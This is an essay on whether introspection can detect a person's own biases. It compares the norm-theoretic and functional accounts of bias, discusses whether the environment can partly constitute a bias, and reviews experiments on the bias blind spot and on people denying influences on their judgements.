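# Can introspection detect one's own biases when the environment partly constitutes them?

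## What does it mean to look inward for a bias, and where could a bias be?

Introspection is the examination of one's own mind, and people often use it to check whether they are biased. *Varieties of Bias*, by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), describes a case in which Mary applies to a graduate program in mathematics and an evaluator, Ms. O, rejects her. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles, but Mary just seems less suitable to her, for reasons that she never states and could not defend if challenged. Suppose that Ms. O feels uneasy afterwards and searches her mind for prejudice against women. She finds a sincere belief in equality and no ill will, and concludes that she treated Mary fairly.

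Psychologists have found evidence that a conclusion like hers deserves little trust, and that people tend to see themselves as less biased than others. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks the problem is more than a quirk of human psychology. In the abstract of a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he claims that someone's social environment can make them biased even when all their inner processes work impeccably. He also claims that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to detect one's own biases, so that even God could not have made people good at it. To assess either claim, we need to know what introspection can reach, what counts as a bias, and what it would take for a bias to lie partly outside the person who has it.

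### What introspection reaches

To introspect is to form a judgement about one's own mind by attending to one's present or very recent thoughts, feelings and reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010), few philosophers would call a process introspective unless it aims at knowledge of mental states, concerns only one's own mind, and concerns what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Seeing in a mirror that you look angry does not qualify, and neither does working out from an old diary that you used to be jealous. Some philosophers add further requirements, such as directness or effort. Others use a looser notion. *Calibrating Introspection*, for example, treats introspection simply as a distinctively first-personal way of forming judgements.

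The usual targets of introspection are attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and conscious experiences, such as pains and moods. So Ms. O can plausibly introspect that she believes in equality and that Mary struck her as a weak candidate. Nobody can introspect the early stages of visual processing, and philosophers generally doubt that people can directly introspect their own character traits. In everyday English, though, people do speak of "introspecting" when they ask themselves whether they are really as kind to their children as they think. A person's bias is much like a trait, because it is a standing tendency to judge in a certain way, and the thoughts of one afternoon are at best a small sample of it.

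Introspection may also fail to reveal what caused a judgement. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and their co-authors asked people to rate supposed job applicants. Some participants had heard that the applicant spilled coffee during the interview. Hearing this strongly affected their ratings of the applicant's flexibility, but they were unaware of the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's explanations of their own behavior in experiments of this kind closely matched the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people work out the causes of their judgements from general theories about how minds work, just as an observer would. That inference remains contentious, and it applies only to causes. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can know their attitudes and sensations themselves with near certainty. On their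 view, Ms. O knows very well that Mary seemed unsuitable to her, but she has to guess whether Mary's being a woman produced that impression.

### Two accounts of bias

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Kelly treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, a view philosophers call the norm-theoretic account. An evaluator who disregards Mary's excellent mathematics grades departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports. If the evaluator tends to do this when the applicant is a woman, the departure is systematic and the evaluator is biased. Random error is not systematic, so a referee whose calls go wrong in no particular pattern is incompetent, not biased. The norm must also be genuine, which helps explain why accusations of bias are so hard to settle, since people who disagree about the right standard will disagree about who departs from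 it.

The main problem with this account is that it seems to count too much as bias. Johnson gives the example of someone who consistently pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", which is a systematic departure from a standard of correctness, but hardly anyone would call it a bias. A critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two more examples, people who keep making the same logical mistake and a basketball referee who misapplies the same rule to both teams equally often. Kelly replies that he is offering an "explication", a sharpened version of a messy everyday concept, which may differ from ordinary usage at the margins as long as it captures what is theoretically important. The reviewer responds that logical errors are hardly marginal cases.

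The reviewer seems right about ordinary usage. Nobody in the counterexamples favors one side over another, and the everyday word "bias" appears to require some favoring. Kelly himself thinks many biases involve a failure to treat like cases alike. The dispute changes little for someone like Ms. O, because rejecting women more readily than equally good men is a bias on either reading. It matters more for people whose surroundings mislead them, since a critic can say that they too are systematically wrong without being biased.

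Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony defend a rival account, the functional account of bias. Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination, so something has to lead a thinker from the evidence to one of them. On the functional account, whatever does this is a bias. Johnson's main example comes from vision. A flat drawing of shaded circles sends the eye a pattern that would be the same if the circles bulged outward, curved inward or lay flat. Most people see some circles bulge and others sink because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is a bias, and it is very useful because sunlight usually does come from above.

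Social bias works the same way on this account. Besides Ms. O, Johnson imagines Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, and MatGPT, a program trained on records of which past students had successful careers in mathematics. Their inner workings have little in common, but all three move from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, and this shared step makes them cases of the same bias.

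Because the functional account doesn't treat biases as inherently good or bad, its defenders must explain what makes some of them bad. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, answers that bad biases are those operating in the wrong contexts, and that the problem lies with the environment. This fits the visual case well, since the assumption about light fails when someone draws a picture that exploits it. It less obviously fits Mr. T, whose assumption about women seems no better in any other context. Johnson suggests drawing on Kelly by defining biases with the functional account, then using norms to separate the harmful ones from the rest.

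Kelly does not accept this division of labor. In his reply to critics, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), he argues that underdetermination is not the best way to understand many paradigm cases of bias. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes, is a plausible example. Someone who dismisses strong evidence against a cherished view is not choosing between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. Johnson had acknowledged this difficulty, crediting Kelly with raising it, and had suggested that such tendencies may have evolved from capacities for dealing with real underdetermination. That is possible, but Johnson also concedes that it would be hard to establish.

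Kelly's own account has the opposite difficulty with *good* biases, such as the one about light, because they do not seem to depart from any genuine norm. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one, in which a coin can be biased without deserving criticism. Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the second sense exists and argues that it cannot protect Kelly's account from counterexamples.

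The choice of account affects what someone looks for when they look inward. On the functional account, they look for an assumption or a habit of moving from one thought to another, and finding one doesn't show that it is a fault. On Kelly's account, they must find a tendency and compare it with a standard that is not one of their mental states. They could therefore know all of their own reasoning and still be wrong about whether they are biased. Kelly's claims about introspection concern bias in his sense, so they should be tested using that sense.

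### Causing a bias and being part of one

Philosophers agree that surroundings can cause biases. A child who grows up hearing that women cannot do mathematics, for example, may come to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether surroundings can also be *part* of what makes someone biased, and they state this dispute in terms of supervenience. One thing supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because the picture cannot change unless at least one pixel changes.

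Some facts about a person consist partly in facts about their surroundings. Being the tallest person in a room is partly a matter of who else is there, so it can end when a taller person walks in, although the first person's body hasn't changed. A suntan is different, because the sun causes it but the tan itself is a state of the skin that remains when the person goes indoors. Likewise, the environment partly constitutes a bias if having the bias consists partly in facts about the person's surroundings. The environment merely causes the bias if it produced an inner state that would now be enough for the bias anywhere.

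We can tell these apart by imagining internal duplicates, two thinkers who are alike in every internal state and process but live in different surroundings. Philosophers also use this method to debate whether the contents of thoughts depend on the world outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam published the best-known case in 1975. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the liquid that people call "water" has a different chemical composition from water on Earth. Many philosophers conclude that a person on Earth and their duplicate there have different thoughts when each thinks about "water". If so, some mental contents are not fixed by facts intrinsic to the thinker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains. Johnson points out that the duplicates' biases about "water" would then differ too. This difference is rather thin, however, because it changes only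 what a bias is about. It leaves open whether surroundings can determine if a person is biased at all.

In *Political Epistemology, Rationality, and Externalism about Bias*, Kelly (2025) uses the name *externalism about bias* for the view that biases don't supervene on what is inside a person. Two people could have the same internal states, causing one another in the same ways, and still differ in their biases. *Internalism about bias* is the opposing view that two people who are alike in these respects must have the same biases.

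Externalism would be true if even one pair of internal duplicates had different biases, so it does not imply that every bias lies partly outside the head. Internalism is often a background assumption. *Implicit Bias, Externalism and Second Person* (2025) identifies it in research that uses the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with words or traits. On the view behind that research, having an implicit bias is just having a certain association in one's mind.

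An example of causing is easily mistaken for an example of constituting. Johnson says that the environment has a constitutive influence on the assumption about light, and remarks that deep-sea creatures, for whom light often comes from below, would have the opposite assumption. But those creatures would have different visual systems, so the example by itself shows only that different surroundings produce different inner workings, which an internalist can accept.

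Another of Johnson's characters, Dr. R, is a better illustration. Dr. R judges applicants by standardized test scores alone and deliberately avoids any information about gender. Mary has low scores, so Dr. R rejects her. Suppose women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, and this also explains why Dr. R's method tends to exclude them. On Johnson's view, one can then argue that Dr. R's evaluation is a form of gender bias. An internal duplicate of Dr. R in a society where access is equal and women don't score lower would follow the same rule with the same thoughts, but would apparently lack the bias. An internalist would probably say that in the first society the tests are biased and Dr. R is not.

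### Why a search might find nothing

The three human evaluators can each look inward, find no bias and be wrong, and the explanation differs from one to the next.

Ms. O has no conscious access to the process that moves her from "woman" to "unsuitable". Johnson describes two ways this can happen. The association may sit "below" awareness, in a part of the mind whose workings she isn't conscious of. Or it may emerge "above" awareness, as a pattern in thoughts that are each conscious. A chess player, for example, can be aware of every move they make and still not notice that they always try to get their queen out early until an opponent complains about it.

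Mr. T knows what his view of women is and has published it. Checking his decision for bias would still not reveal one to him, because he believes the view is true and so the decision matches his own standard of good judgement.

If externalists are right, part of Dr. R's bias lies outside Dr. R. Dr. R may be fully conscious of their reasons and sincerely follow a sensible norm of judging everyone by the same test. The evaluation is biased because of who gets to prepare for the test. Introspection yields judgements about one's own mind, so it cannot directly reveal who gets to prepare, although Dr. R could find out in other ways.

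These failures can occur together, but they need different remedies. Better introspection would help Ms. O but not Mr. T or Dr. R, who already know what they are thinking.

### Accuracy and detection rate

Whether introspection is a reliable way to check for bias depends on what one measures. Accuracy is the share of all self-assessments that are right, while the detection rate is the share of actual biases that the person notices. When biases are rare, accuracy can be high even if the detection rate is low.

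Suppose an evaluator makes 100 decisions, 10 of them biased, and then examines each one for bias. If she judges every decision fair, her accuracy is 90 percent and her detection rate is zero. A more careful evaluator with the same record notices 6 of the 10 biased decisions but wrongly judges 9 of the 90 fair ones to be biased. She is right about 6 biased decisions and 81 fair ones, so her accuracy is 87 percent, slightly lower than the first evaluator's, although her detection rate is 60 percent.

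If 80 of the 100 decisions had been biased, judging them all fair would have been only 20 percent accurate. So accuracy depends heavily on how common bias is, which is often what's in doubt. A high detection rate isn't enough either, because anyone can reach 100 percent by judging every decision biased. A good check has to catch most real biases without raising many false alarms. Kelly describes people as "detectors" of their own biases, which suggests the detection rate. But Kelly also describes introspection as a way to tell *whether* one is biased, and an unbiased person can answer that question correctly by saying they are unbiased.

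## Do people think they are less biased than others because they trust introspection?

In the best-known experiments on how people check themselves for bias, psychologists describe a bias, ask people how prone they are to it, and then ask how prone other people are. Most people rate themselves as less prone than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. These experiments compare the two ratings, but they don't measure how accurately people judge their own biases or how often they detect them.

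A common explanation is that people judge themselves by looking inward, find nothing that feels like bias, and trust the result. If so, we can learn something about introspection from the blind spot, and Ms. O's mistake is ordinary. But people may also rate themselves favorably because they want to think well of themselves, or because the researchers' questions lead them to.

### How large the gap is

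In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including the self-serving bias (taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances) and the halo effect (judging attractive people more favorably than they deserve). The descriptions used "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

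Stanford students might justifiably think they reason better than the average American, so the next year the researchers asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight individual biases.

Describing a bias to people who had just shown it didn't help much either. In another experiment, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and the researchers asked how they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 24 percent of the 79 said their scores would be less favorable than their own ratings, while 63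 percent said their ratings were accurate and 13 percent thought they had been too modest.

In the last experiment, people judged a particular person instead of an average one. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence". The researchers then told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described the self-serving bias and showed both students each other's scores and opinions. On a 7-point scale, students in these pairs rated the influence of their partner's score on their partner's opinion at 4.30, and that of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57.

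Nearly all of this difference came from winners judging losers. Winners rated the influence on themselves at 3.67 and on their partners at 5.00, while losers rated the two almost equally. The losers' opinions of the test were further from the middle of the scale than the winners', so the winners may have been partly right that their partners were more influenced.

These samples were small, but the main result holds up in larger ones. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the surveys with 969 people across three experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. The table compares the average ratings, all on the same 9-point scale.

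| Survey | Participants | Comparison | Self | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, first survey | 24 US students | Average American | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Pronin and colleagues, second survey | 30 US students | Average classmate | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, first experiment | 45 Hong Kong students | Average student at their university | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, second experiment | 303 US adults | Other people | 4.64 | 5.78 |
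| Chandrashekar and colleagues, third experiment | 621 US adults | Average American | 4.69 | 6.48 |

The effect size, *d*, is here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across people. Pooling their three experiments, Chandrashekar and colleagues estimated a *d* of 1.00 (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), compared with 0.86 in the original survey of classmates. They also repeated the experiment on personality traits, and only 9 of 43 Hong Kong students and 109 of 621 Americans conceded that objective measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves.

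Some people see a much larger gap than others do between their own bias and other people's. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, measured this gap with a questionnaire that asks people to rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, using a 7-point scale. A person's score is the average difference between the two ratings. Scores were fairly stable when people answered again eight days later (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among 661 Americans, the average score was 1.48. About 85 percent rated themselves as less biased than the average American by an amount that was at least marginally significant, and only one person showed a significant difference in the other direction.

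People with high blind spot scores were not noticeably better or worse at making decisions. The average correlation between their scores and six measures of decision-making skill was only 0.08. But their scores were related to how they responded to correction. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects from pictures, showed them a guess attributed to another participant, and let them revise. People with a larger blind spot moved less toward the other guess. The effect was small. Even in the analysis where it was strongest, a one-unit increase in the score went with only about five percentage points less weight on the advice. People with high scores were also less receptive to training meant to reduce a different bias. So the blind spot seems to be more than a habit in how people fill in questionnaires, although these results don't show where it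 comes from.

### The case for introspection

Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, uses the title phrase for people's tendency to give their own introspections too much weight as evidence about themselves. People consult their thoughts and motives at the expense of their behavior when they judge themselves, but do the reverse when they judge others. Most biases leave no conscious trace, so a person who looks inward for one will tend to find good intentions and no sign of bias.

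If people overlook their biases because they can't see them from the inside, the gap should disappear for failings they *can* notice. Pronin and colleagues included three such failings in their survey of classmates: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own work will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, 5.68 against 5.05, though the difference could have been due to chance.

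The researchers then tested the prediction on 76 travelers at San Francisco International Airport, who compared themselves with the average traveler there that day on 16 biases. Each traveler answered about half of the questions. Six psychology students separately judged how aware people eventually become of each bias in themselves, and how badly the bias reflects on them. For biases that are hard to notice, the travelers rated themselves an average of 0.53 points less biased than other travelers. For biases that are easy to notice, the difference was 0.04 points.

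The other set of judgements weakens this support. The travelers claimed an advantage of 0.61 points on the more embarrassing biases and none on the less embarrassing ones. The size of the advantage also correlated more strongly with how badly a bias reflects on people (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice (0.42). The hard-to-notice biases were mostly the embarrassing ones, so the survey could not separate the two explanations. Pronin and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that the two factors reinforce each other. In their view, people who notice an embarrassing bias in themselves try to get rid of it, and if they fail, they come to see it as common and forgivable. Pronin's 2009 chapter nevertheless lists the airport survey as evidence for the introspection illusion, although the survey supports self-flattery at least as well.

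In larger replications, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people also rate themselves as better than others on the three noticeable failings (*d* = 0.34), which complicates the prediction. The gap for biases was larger, as the introspection explanation implies. But people don't need to search their minds to know that they procrastinate, so something other than a failed search must produce at least part of the gap.

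Another prediction, made by Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (2005), is that people will admit to bias in general more readily than to bias in a specific judgement. People who have just made a judgement can examine their memory of making it, which will usually seem unbiased. When they consider their judgement in general, they have nothing so definite to examine.

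The researchers divided 99 Cornell students into four groups. The first group predicted how likely they were, compared with other Cornell students, to experience six events, such as getting lung cancer or having an appealing job. The second group only thought about the predictions they would make if asked. The third group looked at the predictions of a student in the first group, and the fourth considered what the average student would predict. Everyone then judged how much wishful thinking had affected, or would affect, those predictions. As expected, students who had just made their own predictions saw the least bias.

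Introspection cannot be the whole reason, though, because the students also saw less bias in another student's actual predictions than in the average student's hypothetical ones, and nobody can introspect on someone else's predictions. Perhaps people are generally less likely to find fault with a specific case than with a general tendency. If they also favor themselves, those two habits together would make the first group's ratings the lowest, whether or not they introspected.

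In the same experiment, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 18 additional students what they expected a typical student to predict. The further another person's predictions strayed from this norm, the more bias the original participants saw in them (a correlation of 0.45). They didn't apply this test to their own predictions, for which the correlation was almost exactly zero. In two later experiments, the researchers similarly found that people regarded a personal connection to an issue as a source of insight in their own case but a source of bias in those who disagreed with them.

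### Thoughts for oneself, behavior for others

People might judge others by their behavior only because they can't read minds. *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) tested this by giving observers access to other people's thoughts. According to Pronin's chapter, participants took the fake test of social intelligence, and this time the researchers told all of them that they had done badly. They thought aloud about whether the test was valid, then rated its validity and judged how biased their rating was. Observers saw each person's score and rating, and half also heard the recorded thoughts.

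Hearing the test-takers' thoughts made no difference to the observers' judgments. Both groups of observers saw more bias in the test-takers than the test-takers saw in themselves. Most of the observers who heard the recordings believed they were genuine, so distrust doesn't explain the result. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers voiced any suspicion in the recordings that they might be biased. The test-takers treated the lack of signs of bias in their thoughts as evidence that they were unbiased, but the observers did not.

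The observers judged bias by behavior instead. The more harshly someone criticized the test after failing it, the more biased the observers thought that person was, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation between test-takers' criticism and their ratings of their own bias was only 0.17. In a second experiment, in which people rated their own traits, the corresponding figures were 0.34 and 0.09. But with 27 test-takers, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test-takers may have paid some attention to their own behavior.

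People may even mean something different by "bias" when they apply the word to themselves than when they apply it to others. Pronin and Kugler asked students what it would mean to be biased in various situations, for example at a roulette table after four reds in a row. Students could choose a thought, that black must be due, or an action, placing an unusually large bet on black. They chose the thought 68 percent of the time when they imagined themselves at the table and 42 percent when they imagined someone else. On Kelly's account, a bias doesn't require such a conscious thought.

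The evidence so far is mostly correlational, but two further experiments changed how people interpreted their introspections. In the first, which Pronin's chapter also reports, students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to deduct 20 percent from the admissions scores of applicants from the Northeast. Nearly all opposed it, wherever they came from, but the researchers expected Northeasterners to be irritated as well. The materials were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the color had been annoying people. Northeasterners who heard this, and so could blame the paper for their irritation, rated themselves as less biased than Northeasterners who did not. The remark had no effect on students from elsewhere.

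This design is clever because the two groups of Northeasterners had the same stake in the plan and differed only in how they could interpret a feeling. It shows that people treat their feelings as evidence of whether they are biased, though the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. But the comparison was between people judging themselves, so it doesn't show that this habit makes people think they are less biased than others.

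In the second experiment, Pronin and Kugler had students read a short article about classic experiments in which unconscious influences guide people's behavior without their noticing. A control group read an unrelated scientific article. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, both groups compared their own susceptibility to various biases with their classmates'. The control group showed the usual blind spot, rating themselves as less susceptible than their classmates, but the students who had read about unconscious influences did not.

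This is the best evidence that trust in introspection sustains the blind spot, because weakening the trust removed the gap. But the gap could also have disappeared because the article said that unconscious influences affect everybody. A student could infer from this that they must be about as biased as their classmates, without changing how they check themselves. Accepting that one is average is also different from noticing a bias. An earlier review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006), left open whether people who learn about the limits of introspection go on to correct their judgements.

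### Rival explanations

Pronin's review attributes the blind spot to naïve realism as well as to introspection. Naïve realism is the assumption that one sees the world as it is, so that people who see it differently must be distorting it. Mr. T, who is sure he is right about women, can suspect his critics of bias without examining himself. In one study Pronin cites, students considered possible responses to terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The more a fellow student's views differed from their own, the more biased they thought that student was.

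The remaining source in Pronin's review is the wish to think well of oneself, which the airport survey could not separate from introspection. Cruz and Mata (2025) separated the two in *Motivated bias blind spot* by describing the same bias to people in two ways, one emphasizing its good outcomes and the other its bad ones. How visible a bias is from the inside should not depend on which outcomes are mentioned, so the introspection explanation gives no obvious reason for the blind spot to change. Yet people reported a smaller blind spot when they read about the good outcomes. In a second study, the more desirable a person thought a bias was, the smaller the blind spot they reported for it.

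Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found a more striking exception. When people favored a belief for moral reasons, they recognized that this had influenced their judgement and still rated their reasoning as ideal. For example, someone might believe the best of a friend despite the evidence and be proud of doing so. This suggests that people can see some of their own biases quite well when they aren't ashamed of them.

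But a general wish to look good doesn't explain who has the largest blind spot. Scopelliti and colleagues found that scores on their scale had only a weak correlation with self-esteem (0.15) and almost none with narcissism (0.04). They also asked 156 people to compare their own ability with others' at two easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and two hard ones, such as juggling. People with a large blind spot rated themselves higher than other participants did on the easy tasks but lower on the hard ones. A wish to feel superior would probably have raised their ratings on both. They seem to have judged by how well they could do each task, without considering how well others could do it.

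These findings are compatible if the desirability of a bias widens or narrows nearly everyone's gap, while some other habit, such as neglecting information about other people, determines whose gap is largest.

The surveys themselves may create much of the gap between how biased people rate themselves and others. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "conversational processes" hypothesis. In a typical question, respondents read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, and then rate how strongly the average person shows it. A cooperative respondent will accept the statement and give the average person a high rating. The statement implies nothing so definite about the respondent, who can choose any rating for themselves. On this view, the gap can appear without people looking inward or making any error.

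Mandel and colleagues tested this hypothesis and two others in experiments with 653 and 404 people from the United States and Canada. They found the usual blind spot, about half a point on a 7-point scale. Ratings of others varied less from person to person than self-ratings did and mostly fell above the middle of the scale, as expected if the wording constrains ratings of others. In the first experiment, 74 percent of people rated others above the midpoint on average, while 50 percent rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78 and 62 percent.

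Mandel and colleagues concluded that the conversational hypothesis had the most support, but these tests hardly distinguish it from the other two. Self-ratings should vary more whichever hypothesis is right, because each person is rating a different self while everyone is rating the same average respondent. And if people rate others as more biased for any reason, more of their ratings of others will fall above the midpoint. A direct test would change the wording and measure the gap. Pronin and colleagues changed it slightly after their first survey, from a claim about "people" to one about "some people", and the gap was smaller but still there. They also changed the comparison group, so we can't tell what the wording contributed.

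A neglected detail of that first survey is better evidence for the conversational hypothesis. The students also rated one of their parents, and rated that parent as no more biased than themselves on any of the eight biases. The introspection explanation doesn't easily explain this, because a student can't look into a parent's mind any more than into the average American's. Mandel and colleagues argue that people know enough about a parent to set the general claim aside. Pronin and colleagues thought that the students were just reluctant to call a family member more biased than themselves. But the fake-test experiment shows that a gap can appear with a specific person too, at least when that person is a stranger who disagrees.

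Mandel and colleagues tested the introspection explanation by asking people how they had arrived at their ratings. Pronin and Kugler had found that, when rating themselves, people reported trying to "get inside" their own heads more than considering how people in general behave, and the reverse when rating others. In the newer experiment, people said they relied more on how people in general behave in both cases, though this preference was slightly weaker when they rated themselves. Differences in strategy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the blind spot.

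This counts against the original result, but it's weak evidence about what people were doing. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about such reports apply equally to both sets of answers. Neither question covered whether people had considered their *own* behavior, the information they supposedly neglect.

The third hypothesis was that people with a large blind spot are in fact less biased, so the gap would reflect insight rather than a failure of introspection. People who did better on a reasoning test showed a slightly larger gap, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. But Mandel and colleagues rejected this explanation because, when they measured people's actual biases, those with larger gaps were mostly no less biased.

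The experiments support the view that introspection is one of several causes of the blind spot. The findings in the purple paper and the article on unconscious influences are hard to explain by wording alone, and introspection alone doesn't easily account for the findings on desirability. Nobody has yet shown how much of the blind spot each factor produces.

### What the gap cannot tell us

Whatever its causes, the gap shows that many people are wrong about how they compare with others. When 79 of 91 Stanford students rated themselves as better than average, Pronin and colleagues reasoned that at most about 46 could be right, so at least 33 had overrated themselves. Sixty of the 79 then stood by their ratings or called them too modest, and at least 14 of those 60 must have been wrong. The argument assumes that "average" means the median, since most people can be better than the mean if a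 few are much worse.

But some of the 60 students were presumably right to insist, and nothing in their answers shows which ones.

Pronin's review notes that people sometimes see themselves as less biased than others because they deny their own bias, and sometimes because they exaggerate other people's. In one set of experiments it describes, offering to pay students for donating blood did not affect their plans to donate, but they assumed it would affect their peers' plans. The students apparently judged themselves correctly but overestimated how much the money would influence their peers. A survey would show them rating themselves as less biased than others, although their introspection had not failed.

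A person's rating of their general susceptibility is also weak evidence of whether they would notice a particular bias when it occurred. Ms. O might think herself fairer than her colleagues and still catch half of her biased decisions, while a student who had read the article on unconscious influences might show no blind spot and never catch one. Even the fake test of social intelligence can't show whether a particular student was biased. Because the scores were random, we know that they influenced opinions of the test overall, but a student who failed and called the test invalid might have said the same after passing. To estimate how often people detect their own biases, researchers need a separate measure of when a person's judgement is biased to compare with that person's reports.

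## When a bias can be measured, do people's own reports match it?

One way to measure a bias is to introduce something that should make no difference to a judgement and see whether it does. Researchers can then ask people whether it affected them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several such experiments. In the most famous one, 52 shoppers looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which pair was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

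None of the shoppers mentioned position when they explained their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost all of them said no, usually with a worried look, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or doubted the interviewer's sanity.

On Kelly's account this is a bias, because identical stockings should get the same rating and the shoppers departed from that standard in a consistent direction. The researchers could measure it without relying on what the shoppers said about themselves.

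### Influences that people deny

Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes with better-known biases. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his looks and accent had made them dislike him.

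Another experiment studied anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a figure one has just seen. Sixty students estimated how the average student would behave in three psychology experiments, and some first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This information strongly affected some estimates and had no effect on others. The students reported relying on it moderately every time.

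People who check themselves for bias can report biases they don't have, as well as miss real ones. When students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, the noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 percent of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

The best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's view that people guess at such causes, as an observer would, is the experiment with the job applicant who spilled coffee. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks and her academic record, and compared each fact's real effect on participants' ratings with the effect they thought it had. The correlation was 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 for ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was. Other people, who read only a brief description of each fact and never saw the application,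 estimated the effects on each rating just as accurately as the participants did.

People commonly take good grades as a sign of intelligence, so a participant could correctly report that grades influenced their judgment without having observed the influence. For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. This test is sensible because if a stranger could guess Ms. O's biases as well as she can, introspection would give her no advantage.

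### What the stockings leave open

Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. They also concede that the factors they manipulated may have been only part of the cause, so people who named something else may have named a more important one. But the pairs of stockings were identical, so a real difference between them could not have been that other cause.

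A more serious difficulty is that the researchers measured influence by comparing groups. We know that position affected the shoppers overall, but not which shoppers it affected. Someone who chose the pair on the right might have chosen it wherever it lay, in which case their denial was true. The study of the job applicant has the same limitation, because it compared participants' average reports with average effects. It could not show whether individuals knew how they differed from the average, which an outside observer would find hard to guess.

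*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment fail to identify what introspection is supposed to reveal. Perhaps a shopper's introspection succeeds if it reveals that the pair on the right seemed more finely knit, even if it doesn't reveal why. But someone checking for bias wants to know why the pair seemed that way.

Finally, the researchers questioned people after they had made their judgements, and did not train them to watch their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people might do better under other conditions, and later researchers have found some in which they do.

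### People who say they are unbiased

Researchers can also ask people how prone they are to a bias and then test them for it. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) compared people's blind spots with their performance on classic tests of bias. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. People with greater cognitive ability didn't have smaller blind spots, and if anything had larger ones.

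This is weaker evidence about introspection than it may seem, because a person can lack the blind spot either by admitting to a bias or by denying that anyone has it. A more direct test would compare each person's self-rating with their own performance. But a test of one bias may include only one or two problems, and nothing could predict such a noisy score well. Still, these results give no sign that people who consider themselves less biased than others have noticed something real about their own minds.

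People might miss a bias because they don't know how they reached a judgement. Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014), in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, addressed this possibility by telling people which method to use. In two experiments, participants rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings from 1 to 9. According to Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?*, one experiment involved 74 Princeton students and the other 85 adults recruited online, and half of the participants were told to note the artist's name. Participants acknowledged that a method like this was biased, but still tended to see the resulting judgements as objective. In the remaining experiment, people who had just failed a test judged its quality, some by focusing on its weaknesses. They also recognized that the method was biased, but did not conclude that their judgement was biased.

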